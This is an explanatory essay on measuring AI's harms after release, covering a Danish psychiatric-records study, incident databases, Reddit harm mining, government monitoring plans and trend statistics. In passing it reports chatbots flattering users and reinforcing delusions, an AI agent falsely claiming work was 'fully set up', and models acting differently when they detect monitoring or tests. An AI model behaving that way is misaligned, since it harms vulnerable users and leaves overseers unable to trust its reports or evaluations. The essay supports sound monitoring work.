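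Psychiatrists' notes can link AI and harm more directly, because one sentence may mention both. A team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor of psychiatry, searched such notes in Denmark and found several dozen patients whose use of chatbots may have made their illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

The notes came from the public psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. The study covered all 53,974 patients who had at least one contact with the service between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, and 10.7 million of their notes. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP". They had asked ChatGPT to suggest likely misspellings.

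The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, looking for signs that a chatbot had contributed to symptoms, for example by reinforcing a delusion or answering questions about methods of suicide. After discussing the cases they disagreed on, they identified 38 patients whose notes showed such signs.

| What the team found in the notes | Patients |
|---|---|
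| Possible harm, all kinds | 38 |
| – delusions | 11 |
| – suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| – eating disorders | 5 |
| – each other category, such as mania or anxiety | fewer than 5 |
| Apparently constructive use for mental health | 32 |
| Help with practical tasks | 20 |

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07 per cent, but this isn't a useful rate and doesn't show that chatbots harmed that share of patients. It matches OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania only by coincidence.

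Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. A case could be counted only if the subject came up, the clinician recorded it and the note contained one of the 22 search terms. The search would miss a patient who talked to a chatbot every night if the note called it only "the AI" or used the name of a rival product. The true number of affected patients could be many times higher. The study also doesn't show how many of the 53,974 patients used chatbots, so there is no way to calculate the risk to those who did.

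Some of the 38 may not belong in the count either. People with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology, and a patient who became fixated on ChatGPT might otherwise have become fixated on something else. The researchers say the notes are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The table also can't show whether chatbots do patients more harm than good, because clinicians have more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged someone to stop eating than that it helped with a shopping list.

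Mentions of chatbots became more frequent over the period, but this is weak evidence that the harm was growing. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also believes that his team saw only "the tip of the iceberg", and he may be right on both counts. Atmospheric scientists can use a calibration tank to measure changes in an instrument's sensitivity, but nobody had an equivalent way to measure how much more likely staff had become to record chatbot use.

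Østergaard had been receiving accounts from chatbot users, and especially from their relatives, since 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. His team learned of the problem from these accounts, not from the records, and then searched the records for what people had described. It had used the same method before to look for effects of the pandemic and of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on patients. Researchers can use old notes to answer new questions, but someone has to supply the search terms each time.

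An undirected look at the same records would almost certainly have missed these cases. Eleven patients with delusions over almost three years would not noticeably change the number of psychotic patients in a service that treated 54,000 people. The study is valuable because it shows that clinicians were seeing cases like those the relatives had described. To learn how common such cases are, the service would have to ask every patient, including those who seem well, an identically worded question about chatbots each year.

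## Reports of AI harms from the people affected

Reports from users and their relatives can reveal harms that no researcher has listed, because people describe whatever went wrong for them. Reports of this kind prompted Søren Østergaard's search of psychiatric notes.

NOAA's station staff collect air samples whether or not anyone is worried, but a report of AI harm exists only if somebody notices the harm, suspects that AI caused it and tells someone who keeps a record. The number of reports therefore depends on people's attention and patience as well as on the amount of harm.

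### How drug regulators screen reports

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected ones after a drug goes on sale. These reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so regulators can't use them to calculate the risk of a side effect. Instead, they check whether the side effect makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for others.

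Britain's medicines regulator uses the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. It compares an effect's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about all other drugs. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Hearing loss | Other effects | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 12 | *b* = 188 | 200 |
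| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 49,500 | 50,000 |

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (12/200) / (500/50,000) = 0.06 / 0.01 = 6

Hearing loss makes up 6 per cent of the reports about drug X but only 1 per cent of the others, a ratio of 6. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* sets out one test for whether such a result deserves attention. The ratio must be at least 2, with at least three cases and a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above 1. Chi-squared, which measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, must be at least 4. For drug X, the interval runs from 3.4 to 10.5 and chi-squared is about 49, so the result meets the test.

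A computer can repeat this for every drug and every effect in the database, so nobody has to suspect hearing loss in advance. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but a ratio of 6 doesn't mean that drug X makes hearing loss six times as likely. If the manufacturer fixes a fault that caused rashes, and reports of other effects fall from 188 to 88, the ratio doubles to 12, although just as many patients lose their hearing. If instead a newspaper article prompts 60 more patients to report hearing loss they wouldn't otherwise have reported, the ratio rises from 6 to nearly 28.

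Reports can also show who is at risk. After Covid vaccination began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, among their own patients. Researchers later analysed reports to VAERS, the US system for vaccine side effects, and found the problem concentrated in younger men. Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that breaking down the reports by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner.

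### Databases built from the news

The best-known public collections of AI harms consist mainly of news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines two of them. One is the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit articles and human editors decide what to include. It had 1,460 incidents at the time of the study, and 123 named contributors had supplied 84 per cent of all submissions.

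The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other. Its monitor uses language models to sort news coverage from around the world. It had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could have led to harm. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so it may count an event again if a newspaper covers it again a week later.

This can badly distort a trend. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Once they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

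The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using a language model, the team estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of the estimated conversations came from two entries about broad patterns, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about suicidal users.

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm must pass through to enter a database of AI harms. Someone must detect it, recognise AI's part in it, record it and report it. The report must then reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If half the cases reaching each stage got through it, one in 64 would enter the database. A shocking case with an English-speaking victim and a famous chatbot is much more likely to get through, while harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes is unlikely to if it happens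 in a country whose news the database barely covers.

More specialised collections have similar gaps. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and its largest source is a research website. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found no accounts by children.

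### Asking people directly

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", a system closer to the one for vaccines. People affected by one AI system would describe their experiences, and whoever ran the scheme would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. Because all the reports would concern the same system, they would be easier to compare than news stories about hundreds of products. For example, a hospital might learn that its AI note-taker often makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

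Dai and colleagues emphasise combining reports because many complaint systems don't do it. The US consumer finance regulator, for example, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action resulting from them.

They think social media combined people's reports by accident when ChatGPT began flattering users excessively in April 2025. Likes and reposts on Twitter showed that many people had the same problem, and screenshots of absurd praise spread because they were funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit, which is divided into thousands of discussion forums, were describing relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days, but didn't publish its estimate of how many users showed signs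 of psychosis or mania until that October. The delusions were also much harder to fix, so the difference in publicity only partly explains the slower response.

A company that runs its own reporting scheme knows when it changed its model and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside group can put pressure on the company, but it lacks usage data and often depends on temporary grants.

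In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues designed a government reporting system for AI after comparing 11 American reporting schemes, most of them for medicine, transport and computer security. The law would require developers to report severe events, starting with a short list, and users could volunteer reports of less serious harms. To encourage honesty, they suggest protecting people who report promptly from some penalties, as the US aviation scheme does for pilots. Researchers would have access to anonymised reports.

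The short list would keep trivial complaints from overwhelming officials, but it would also limit compulsory reporting to harms that had already been defined. Any other harm could be reported only voluntarily, at least until officials revised the list, which Gailmard and colleagues want them to do regularly.

### Sorting half a million Reddit posts

People already describe their experiences with AI online, so researchers can also collect reports without asking for them. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gathered 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on 1,000 Reddit forums. They used one of Google's Gemini models to pick out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI, including serious anxiety about AI.

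The model then summarised each post and extracted short descriptions of the problems, such as "API token leaks". It merged similar descriptions in batches until about 43,000 remained, and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers deliberately didn't give it an existing list of AI harms to start from. They checked samples of its work by hand:

| Step | Sample | Result |
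|---|---|---|
| Selecting posts about harm | 100 posts | 70% of the selected posts were relevant |
| Summarising posts | 100 posts | 93% factual, 96% complete |
| Assigning categories | 60 posts | 89% of labels correct |

At the first step, the team accepted many false alarms to miss as little as possible, and reported that the model found 97 per cent of the relevant posts. That figure is probably too high, because the sample contained 50 selected and 50 rejected posts, whereas rejected posts were far more common in the full collection. The published scores imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. If the same share of all rejected posts were relevant, the model would have missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts and found about 400,000, or 80 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single mistake, but it shows how a balanced sample can overstate the share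 of relevant posts a model finds.

The clearest new category was grief at losing an AI companion, which was missing from every expert list that Rowe and colleagues reviewed. About 8,500 posts described this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. One user was grateful for a model that had been "my companion for the last six months".

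The authors say that the effect was visible in their data within days. But they analysed the posts afterwards, and OpenAI had already temporarily brought back GPT-4o in response to complaints, so it didn't need this method to learn that people were upset. The study's contribution was to identify this grief as a recurring harm, count it and connect it with similar distress after changes at Character.AI, another chatbot company.

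The method is weaker on harms to society. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 kinds of risk on a leading expert list, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. Some posts discussed these subjects, but too few to form a category. A new harm could be missed in the same way, because it is likely to be rare at first, and it could be among the 23,000 descriptions that were left out.

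### Missing denominators and waves of publicity

A rise in reports may only mean that more people use AI, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate use and harm separately. For their self-harm question, they combined ChatGPT's user numbers and its rivals' share of web traffic with OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. This gave about 4 million relevant American conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's test results, they estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

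The number of bad responses rose, but their share of these conversations fell from 60 per cent to about a third. The totals are uncertain because OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations, which probably go wrong more often than ordinary ones, and because the team assumed that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. The team's simulation gave only a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. Still, no one could have seen signs of this possible improvement in the raw counts from the news.

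The effect of publicity is harder to correct for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public interest in AI raises the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that journalists may later stop covering such incidents once they become familiar. Because this bias changes over time, comparing two years doesn't cancel it out.

One partial remedy is to track the share of posts about a subject instead of the number. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) did this for the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which averaged 125 posts a day over three years but about 700 a day in the week after GPT-5 came out. Using shares removes the effect of a general surge like that one, but not the effect of a news story that prompts many people to write about one particular harm.

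### Harms that nobody complains about

The same study describes a way to detect slow changes. A program identified recurring themes in the posts, and a statistical test checked each day whether a theme's share of posts had risen more than 5 per cent above its earlier average. The researchers designed the test to limit the chance of a false alarm to 10 per cent, however long it ran. When they applied it to old posts, the growth in posts about using ChatGPT for therapy triggered an alarm on 29 October 2024, about six months before the flattering update.

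Nobody on the forum had to notice the trend, just as no single flask of air could show that the decline of CFC-11 had slowed. But the researchers chose to test therapy because they knew it had become important. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and might have looked harmless. When the themes were learned only from the first 16 weeks of posts, there was no therapy alert. Newspapers were already writing about chatbot therapy that October, and many users said it had helped them. The alert would have justified a closer look at how therapy with ChatGPT was affecting people, but it was not evidence of harm.

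For harms that build up in one person, Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest accepting reports from family and friends, who may recognise a delusion that the user can't, and reports that cover weeks of conversation instead of a single answer.

Some AI harms go unreported because the people affected don't notice them. One Reddit user discovered only by testing that an AI agent had never built the system it had repeatedly described as "fully set up". Rowe and colleagues recommend keeping logs of what agents actually do. For harms that are too private or too widespread for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI companies.

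Reddit also leaves out many of the people affected, since its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe's team suggests applying its method to forums in other languages. That would help, but it would still miss people who don't write about their problems online.

### What people notice before the data do

Reports are likely to reveal a harm faster than measurement when the harm is sudden or severe and its connection with AI is obvious. A person whose AI agent has deleted all their files can tell something is wrong without a baseline. Reports also have an advantage when a harm is serious but rare, or when nobody has thought to measure it. For example, relatives told Østergaard about delusions that were probably too rare to change the totals in psychiatric records.

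Measurement works better than personal reports when each person's loss is small or has no visible cause. A graduate who gets no reply to a job application can't tell whether AI was involved, and may never learn that thousands of others got no reply either. Researchers found the gap in young people's employment only by comparing payroll records for millions of workers.

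## Proposals for public monitoring of AI's effects

The study of young workers was possible because ADP happened to keep payroll records for its customers. Several groups want governments or public institutes to measure AI's effects deliberately, year after year. Their plans differ mainly in how much access to AI companies' data they would need, and governments have adopted only parts of them.

### What an ordinary customer can measure

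Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, who worked at Anthropic, made an early case for public monitoring of AI's effects in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), published the year before ChatGPT appeared. They pointed out that governments had been unprepared for facial recognition and faked videos, although researchers had been developing the underlying technology for well over a decade.

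Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to track how AI systems already on sale perform and affect people, and which new capabilities researchers are developing. Their main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project showed that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than 100 systems and also found significant disparities. Both were occasional audits, but companies keep updating their products, so Whittlestone and Clark proposed running such tests continuously. They also suggested tracking AI adoption and spending in each sector and keeping a national record of harms.

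Officials would choose the questions and keep the data, while universities or contractors could do some of the work. Apart from some confidential exchanges about national security, the officials would have no privileged access to companies. They would read published research and test products that any customer could buy. A government could therefore start without a new law or the companies' cooperation, but it would miss a lot. For example, an official with an ordinary account could have measured how often ChatGPT flattered people in April 2025, but not how many of them acted on the flattery.

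Whittlestone and Clark's plan would mostly reveal changes in things that officials had already decided to measure. They recommend starting with small projects that meet a clear need in government, because a measurement body may otherwise produce figures that nobody uses. This is sensible, but it favours known problems, and CFC-11 no longer looked like a problem by 2012.

### What governments could ask companies for

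Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, would have governments collect data from the companies themselves. The company that runs a model on its servers, known as the host, can see how much people use it. A company that builds a product on the model, as the language-teaching app Duolingo did with GPT-4, can see what they use it for. Much of the evidence of harm lies elsewhere, in incident reports, surveys and economic statistics. Stein and colleagues want governments to link all of this information, and they suggest data points to start with, including these:

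| Data point | Possible use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use in each industry | Spot heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors | May reveal business opportunities to rivals |
| Amount of use in each region | Compare with local economic outcomes | May reveal business opportunities to rivals |
| Minutes a month when a model is unavailable | Limit harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already encourages reliability |
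| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening CVs | Decide which uses to regulate first | May reveal business opportunities to rivals |
| How often AI uses tools such as a web browser | Judge how far it can act by itself | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chats, with users' consent | Study flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; people who agree may be unusual |
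| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse |

The last drawback would distort any trend, because a company that improved its search for misuse would close more accounts and appear to have a growing problem, while a careless company would look safe.

Governments could ask for these figures or require them by law. Britain's statistics office can already compel businesses to answer its surveys and regularly receives aggregated data from payment companies. Stein and colleagues think a similar arrangement might work for AI. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but the companies that choose to answer may not be typical.

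One of their examples shows why linking the data could help. Usage figures might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems. If one of those systems marks down people with certain names, the same applicants could fail at one employer after another without knowing why. Neither the usage figures nor any single rejection would reveal the pattern, but a regulator with the figures would know which systems to test and which industries' hiring records to examine.

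Linked data would also have improved the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on estimates of exposure to AI because they didn't know how much each employer used it. Figures for actual use would be better, but they wouldn't establish the cause, because industries that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in many ways, including how much they over-hired during the pandemic.

Governments would still collect only the types of data on a list. Stein and colleagues expect officials to request one data point, study it and use what they learn to choose the next. They acknowledge that this works only if governments know enough to ask for the right things. The anonymised chats are an exception because researchers could search them years later, as they can test stored air samples, for something nobody had thought of when the chats were collected.

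Some use would fall outside the system. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it privately, so no large host has usage data to hand over.

### Monitoring a product and monitoring society

Most existing work on monitoring AI concerns whether a particular product works properly. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed this work for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They held three workshops with more than 250 participants in total, read 87 papers and sorted what they learned into six categories:

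| Category | Question | One of the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | There are often no correct answers to check against |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Records are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people and of high quality? | Little research on how people and AI influence each other |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
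| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations don't track breaches of their terms of use |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Incident records may miss harm spread across thousands of people |

Rao and colleagues give unforeseen outputs as one of three main reasons to monitor AI. A model can respond differently to the same request, and users keep giving it inputs its developers never tried, so tests before release can't cover everything. They also hope monitoring will reveal unexpected consequences when organisations put AI to new uses.

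Their report lists obstacles and doesn't propose a method for finding such surprises. Several would make surprises hard to recognise. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines for performance, and how far a system should depart from its baseline before somebody intervenes. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others worried about the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be.

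Participants also asked who should do the monitoring. The companies that build and run AI systems have the best access, but they see only part of what happens. A developer may not know how customers use its model in their products, and an employer may not know that its staff use chatbots on personal accounts.

Even perfect monitoring of every AI product would miss some of AI's effects on society. Rao and colleagues deliberately limit their report to AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, leaving out social indicators and wider economic trends. Suppose that a program for drafting legal documents makes no errors, never breaks down and pleases every law firm that buys it. The program would pass every check, but the firms might be hiring fewer trainees each year, and someone would have to count trainees to notice the decline.

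*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls for more attention to the second-order effects of AI, which are the longer-term results of people using it. Standard tests, which give a model fixed questions and score its answers, measure only first-order effects, meaning the model's immediate output. The paper proposes field tests in which hundreds or thousands of volunteers use an AI system repeatedly over days or weeks. Researchers would randomly vary what the volunteers see, record the conversations and ask people what they did afterwards. Independent testing hubs, with staff from universities, industry and civil society, could run the trials.

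This design could find something new, because researchers would describe whatever happened instead of marking answers right or wrong. They wouldn't need a company's logs, since the volunteers would agree to share their own conversations. But the trials would be too small to detect rare harms and too short to detect slow ones. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a week-long trial with 1,000 typical users would include 0.7 such cases on average, and about half of such trials would include none.

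More than 100 people from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society helped draw up a list of priorities for AI safety research around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They said research greatly under-emphasises AI's effects on society, and called for more study of its impact on jobs, inequality, education and mental health. They also wanted to measure how far AI companies rely on AI for their own research, and proposed secure systems that would let authorities see how companies use powerful models internally. To find unknown risks, they proposed quick, broad screening of each model before release. That might catch a strange behaviour in the model, but not an effect that appears only after millions of people have used it for a year. The list was a research agenda, so it did not make any institution responsible for taking the measurements.

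### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep monitoring them after sale (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73). High-risk uses include hiring, education, migration control and access to essential services.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The delay was meant to allow time for technical standards and other support, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification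 of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so the new dates may not formally apply to them. This probably makes little difference in practice, because both articles concern high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules that define those systems.

A separate part of the act, in force since August 2025, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It is still unclear which incidents they must report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the company had to file. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents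 might not be. Until the duty is clearer, the number of reports will depend partly on how cautiously each company's lawyers interpret it.

The amendment strengthened the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose AI. Cuatrecasas notes that the office can now demand information, inspect premises and impose fines when one company or group makes both the model and the product. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such powers may uncover what went wrong in a known case, but they are less suited to finding a slow change in society, which may not involve an incident or a breach of the act.

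Another provision requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to add machine-readable marks to the output. According to Lewis Silkin, a grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. If the marks survive, researchers could count AI-generated material online without relying on words such as "delves". But people can easily remove marks from text, and counting AI-generated articles would not reveal their effects, just as Kobak's word counts did not.

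### The public series that exist

Some public bodies already collect repeated measurements. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and Stein and colleagues cite this survey as a model for other governments. The OECD's monitor tracks news reports of incidents, and the Stanford dashboard tracks employment in occupations exposed to AI. Each source covers one subject and is run by a separate organisation, so a researcher comparing AI use with harm would have to combine figures that were not designed to be combined.

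National AI institutes have concentrated on models before release. By 2024 the British and American institutes had voluntary agreements with leading developers to test new models, and Stein and colleagues suggested extending these agreements to cover data from after release. At least one institute has since studied monitoring after release, but the resulting NIST report lists obstacles and does not set up a programme of measurement. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the EU's AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The review could become a baseline if the office repeated it each year with the same definitions.

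Tanjaya and Pratt wrote *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* for Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition whose members include AI companies. They urge policymakers to draw up plans for national bodies that would monitor AI after release. They also want companies to publish usage figures, incidents, user feedback and research on social effects, preferably in a common format.

### The case for testing named hazards first

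A government could spend its limited money and skilled staff on targeted tests instead. The best argument for doing so is that monitoring detects a harm only after it has begun. A delay of five years did limited damage in the case of CFC-11, but a much shorter delay could be disastrous with an engineered virus. The group that met in Singapore warned that a major biological attack with the help of AI may be possible within months or years, and that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within months. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the best time to find a dangerous ability is before release.

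A targeted test also gives a company or regulator something definite to act on. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the developer can withhold the model or add safeguards. But if monitoring showed that loneliness rose in the regions that used AI most, researchers might argue about the cause for years, as they have about young people's jobs.

Monitoring could be expensive too. Participants in the NIST workshops complained about its cost and the shortage of qualified experts, some of whom could otherwise be testing models. Schwartz and colleagues concede that many people consider studies of AI in real settings slower and more resource-intensive than standard tests. Neither Whittlestone and Clark nor Stein and colleagues estimate what their schemes would cost, which makes it hard to judge whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

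But targeted tests are less dependable than this argument suggests. The Singapore group acknowledged that a model might behave worse than anything testers find, and that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Tests can also omit a hazard experts already know about, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy.

Targeted tests should still come first for sudden, irreversible harms that people can already describe. They are a poor substitute for monitoring when harm builds up slowly, since no test of a model before release can show whether law firms will hire fewer trainees. Some of that monitoring would not take experts away from testing. A statistics office, for example, could add a few questions about AI to a survey it already runs and repeat them every year, without needing anyone trained to test models.

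## What the atmospheric cases required, and where AI differs

If a statistics office asks the same questions about AI every year, it will build up a baseline. The atmospheric networks had that and several other advantages, some of which came from the nature of the gases and owed nothing to planning:

- Air mixes, so a few stations can represent a hemisphere.
- Most of the gases last for years, so a release is still in the air when someone measures it.
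- Chemists know roughly how fast each gas breaks down, so they can calculate how its concentration ought to change.
- A part per trillion means the same now as it did in 1978, because laboratories keep checking their standards.
- Tanks of old air let researchers go back and measure gases that nobody had thought of.
- The Montreal Protocol's members meet every year and can press a country to act.

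No discovery needed all six conditions. One station inside the polar vortex was enough to reveal the ozone hole, even though the vortex stops air from mixing. Vollmer's team could detect HCFC-132b without an expected curve because the air before 1995 contained none of it. Scientists detected the excess HFC-23, but no compliance case followed. Every discovery did need a measurement that stayed comparable from year to year and some idea of the normal value. The other conditions let scientists detect smaller changes with fewer stations, or act on them.

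The sources of data on AI meet these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | Company usage data | Biomedical papers | Payroll records | Psychiatric notes | Public posts and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few samples represent the whole | No, each company sees only its own users | Yes, within that field | Partly, too many large firms | No, one Danish region | No, only people who report or post |
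| Traces last | Often not, chats expire | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff write them down | Yes, if someone notices the harm |
| Known normal course | Rarely | Yes, from before 2023 | Disputed | No | No |
| Fixed units | Only if definitions stay the same | Yes, for word counts | Mostly | No, staff became more alert | No, publicity alters reporting |
| Old samples open to new questions | Seldom | Yes | Yes, for ADP's partners | Yes, with new search terms | Yes, for public posts |
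| A body that acts | The company, if it chooses | None | None | None | The company, under pressure |

Of the five sources, biomedical papers meet the most conditions, but word counts in them show only that people use AI. Psychiatric notes contain much more direct evidence of harm but meet far fewer of the conditions. None of the five has an equivalent of the Montreal Protocol to act on its findings, so even a convincing result may not lead to action.

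### Effects that stay where they fall

A large release of CFC-11 in Shandong slightly raises the readings in Tasmania a year or so later. Most of AI's effects don't spread like this. If a chatbot persuades a man in Leeds to stop taking his medicine, nothing changes in the records of a hospital in Boston. Anyone who wants to count such cases has to sample people like him.

Location matters a great deal for anything that mixes poorly, such as ozone near the ground, where it is a short-lived pollutant. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) estimated that a trend of 5 per cent a decade in this ozone would take about 12 years to detect at Cape Grim but about 56 in Samoa, where the readings vary much more. They also noted that the quantity with the largest expected change isn't always the best one to watch, because a smaller change in a steadier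 quantity may be detectable sooner.

Because most effects of AI mix poorly, researchers may have more trouble noticing a change but less trouble finding where it happened. A payroll record includes the employer and the occupation, whereas CFC-11 carries little information about its origin by the time it reaches a remote station. A few effects of AI do mix, such as the vocabulary that authors pick up from one another's papers.

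AI systems also change every few months. A molecule of CFC-11 does the same damage in any decade, but ChatGPT has run on several models with different faults, and people have found new uses for it. A five-year record of ChatGPT's effects would combine the effects of several products on a changing group of users.

Comparisons also become harder as AI spreads. Even in Britain, more than a quarter of biomedical papers in 2025 showed signs of AI assistance. Researchers can still compare heavy with light use, but they will find few places with no use. People who avoid chatbots are an imperfect comparison group, because they probably differ from users in other ways, and employers may still use AI to screen their job applications.

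### How long a trend takes to show

Weatherhead and colleagues give a formula for the number of years of monthly measurements needed to detect a steady trend:

*n* = [(3.3 × *σ* / |*ω*|) × √((1 + *φ*) / (1 − *φ*))]^(2/3)

Here *ω* is the trend in per cent a year and *σ* is the noise, meaning the typical size of random month-to-month variation, in per cent. The autocorrelation *φ* measures how strongly one month's noise resembles the next month's. When *φ* is 0 the months are unrelated, and when it is near 1 an unusually high month is almost always followed by another. Autocorrelation slows detection because a run of high months can look like the start of a trend.

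The 3.3 sets how certain the result has to be. Researchers usually accept a trend as real at 95 per cent confidence if their estimate is at least twice its standard error, the typical error in such an estimate. Because estimates scatter around the true value, the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors for nine records out of ten to pass this test. The power of 2/3 arises because the standard error is inversely proportional to *n*^(3/2), where *n* is the length of the record.

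Take noise of 2 per cent, an autocorrelation of 0.3 and a trend of 0.5 per cent a year:

*n* = [(3.3 × 2 / 0.5) × √(1.3 / 0.7)]^(2/3) = (13.2 × 1.36)^(2/3) ≈ 6.9 years

Detecting the same trend would take 20 years if the noise were 10 per cent, or 11 years with the original noise but an autocorrelation of 0.8. Some of AI's effects are much faster, though. The estimated share of abstracts written with AI help rose from 9 to 53 per cent in two years. A trend of 4 per cent a year, instead of 0.5, would take 1.7 years to detect in the original record.

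It is also hard to predict how long a new series must run to detect a trend, because nobody yet knows how noisy the series is. For ozone measured at Tateno in Japan, the formula gives 13.6 years to detect a trend of 0.3 per cent a year. But Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that if scientists had only two years of data to estimate the autocorrelation from, the true answer could be anywhere from 9 to 20 years. Someone who starts a series on AI today therefore can't promise when it will produce a result.

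These figures also hold only if the method of measurement never changes. If a new instrument shifts all later readings by an unknown amount halfway through the record, detection takes roughly 50 per cent longer, for a total of about 11 years in the main example. Ignoring the shift is worse, because a jump of 3 per cent in the middle of a seven-year record looks like a trend of about 0.6 per cent a year, which is larger than the real trend in the example.

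AI companies may change their methods much more often than that. If a company replaced its classifier every January and never compared the new one with the old, only the slope within each year would count as evidence. By an extension of the same reasoning, the seven-year trend would take well over 200 years to detect.

Overlapping measurements avoid most of this loss. In one example from Weatherhead and colleagues, an unknown shift halfway through a ten-year record makes the trend estimate 1.8 times as uncertain. With good side-by-side comparisons of the old and new instruments, the factor falls to 1.2. A company should also avoid introducing a new classifier in the same week as a new model. Monitoring should reveal a jump in flattery after a model's release, but if both changed at once, nobody could tell whether the model or the classifier had caused it.

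### The price of watching everything

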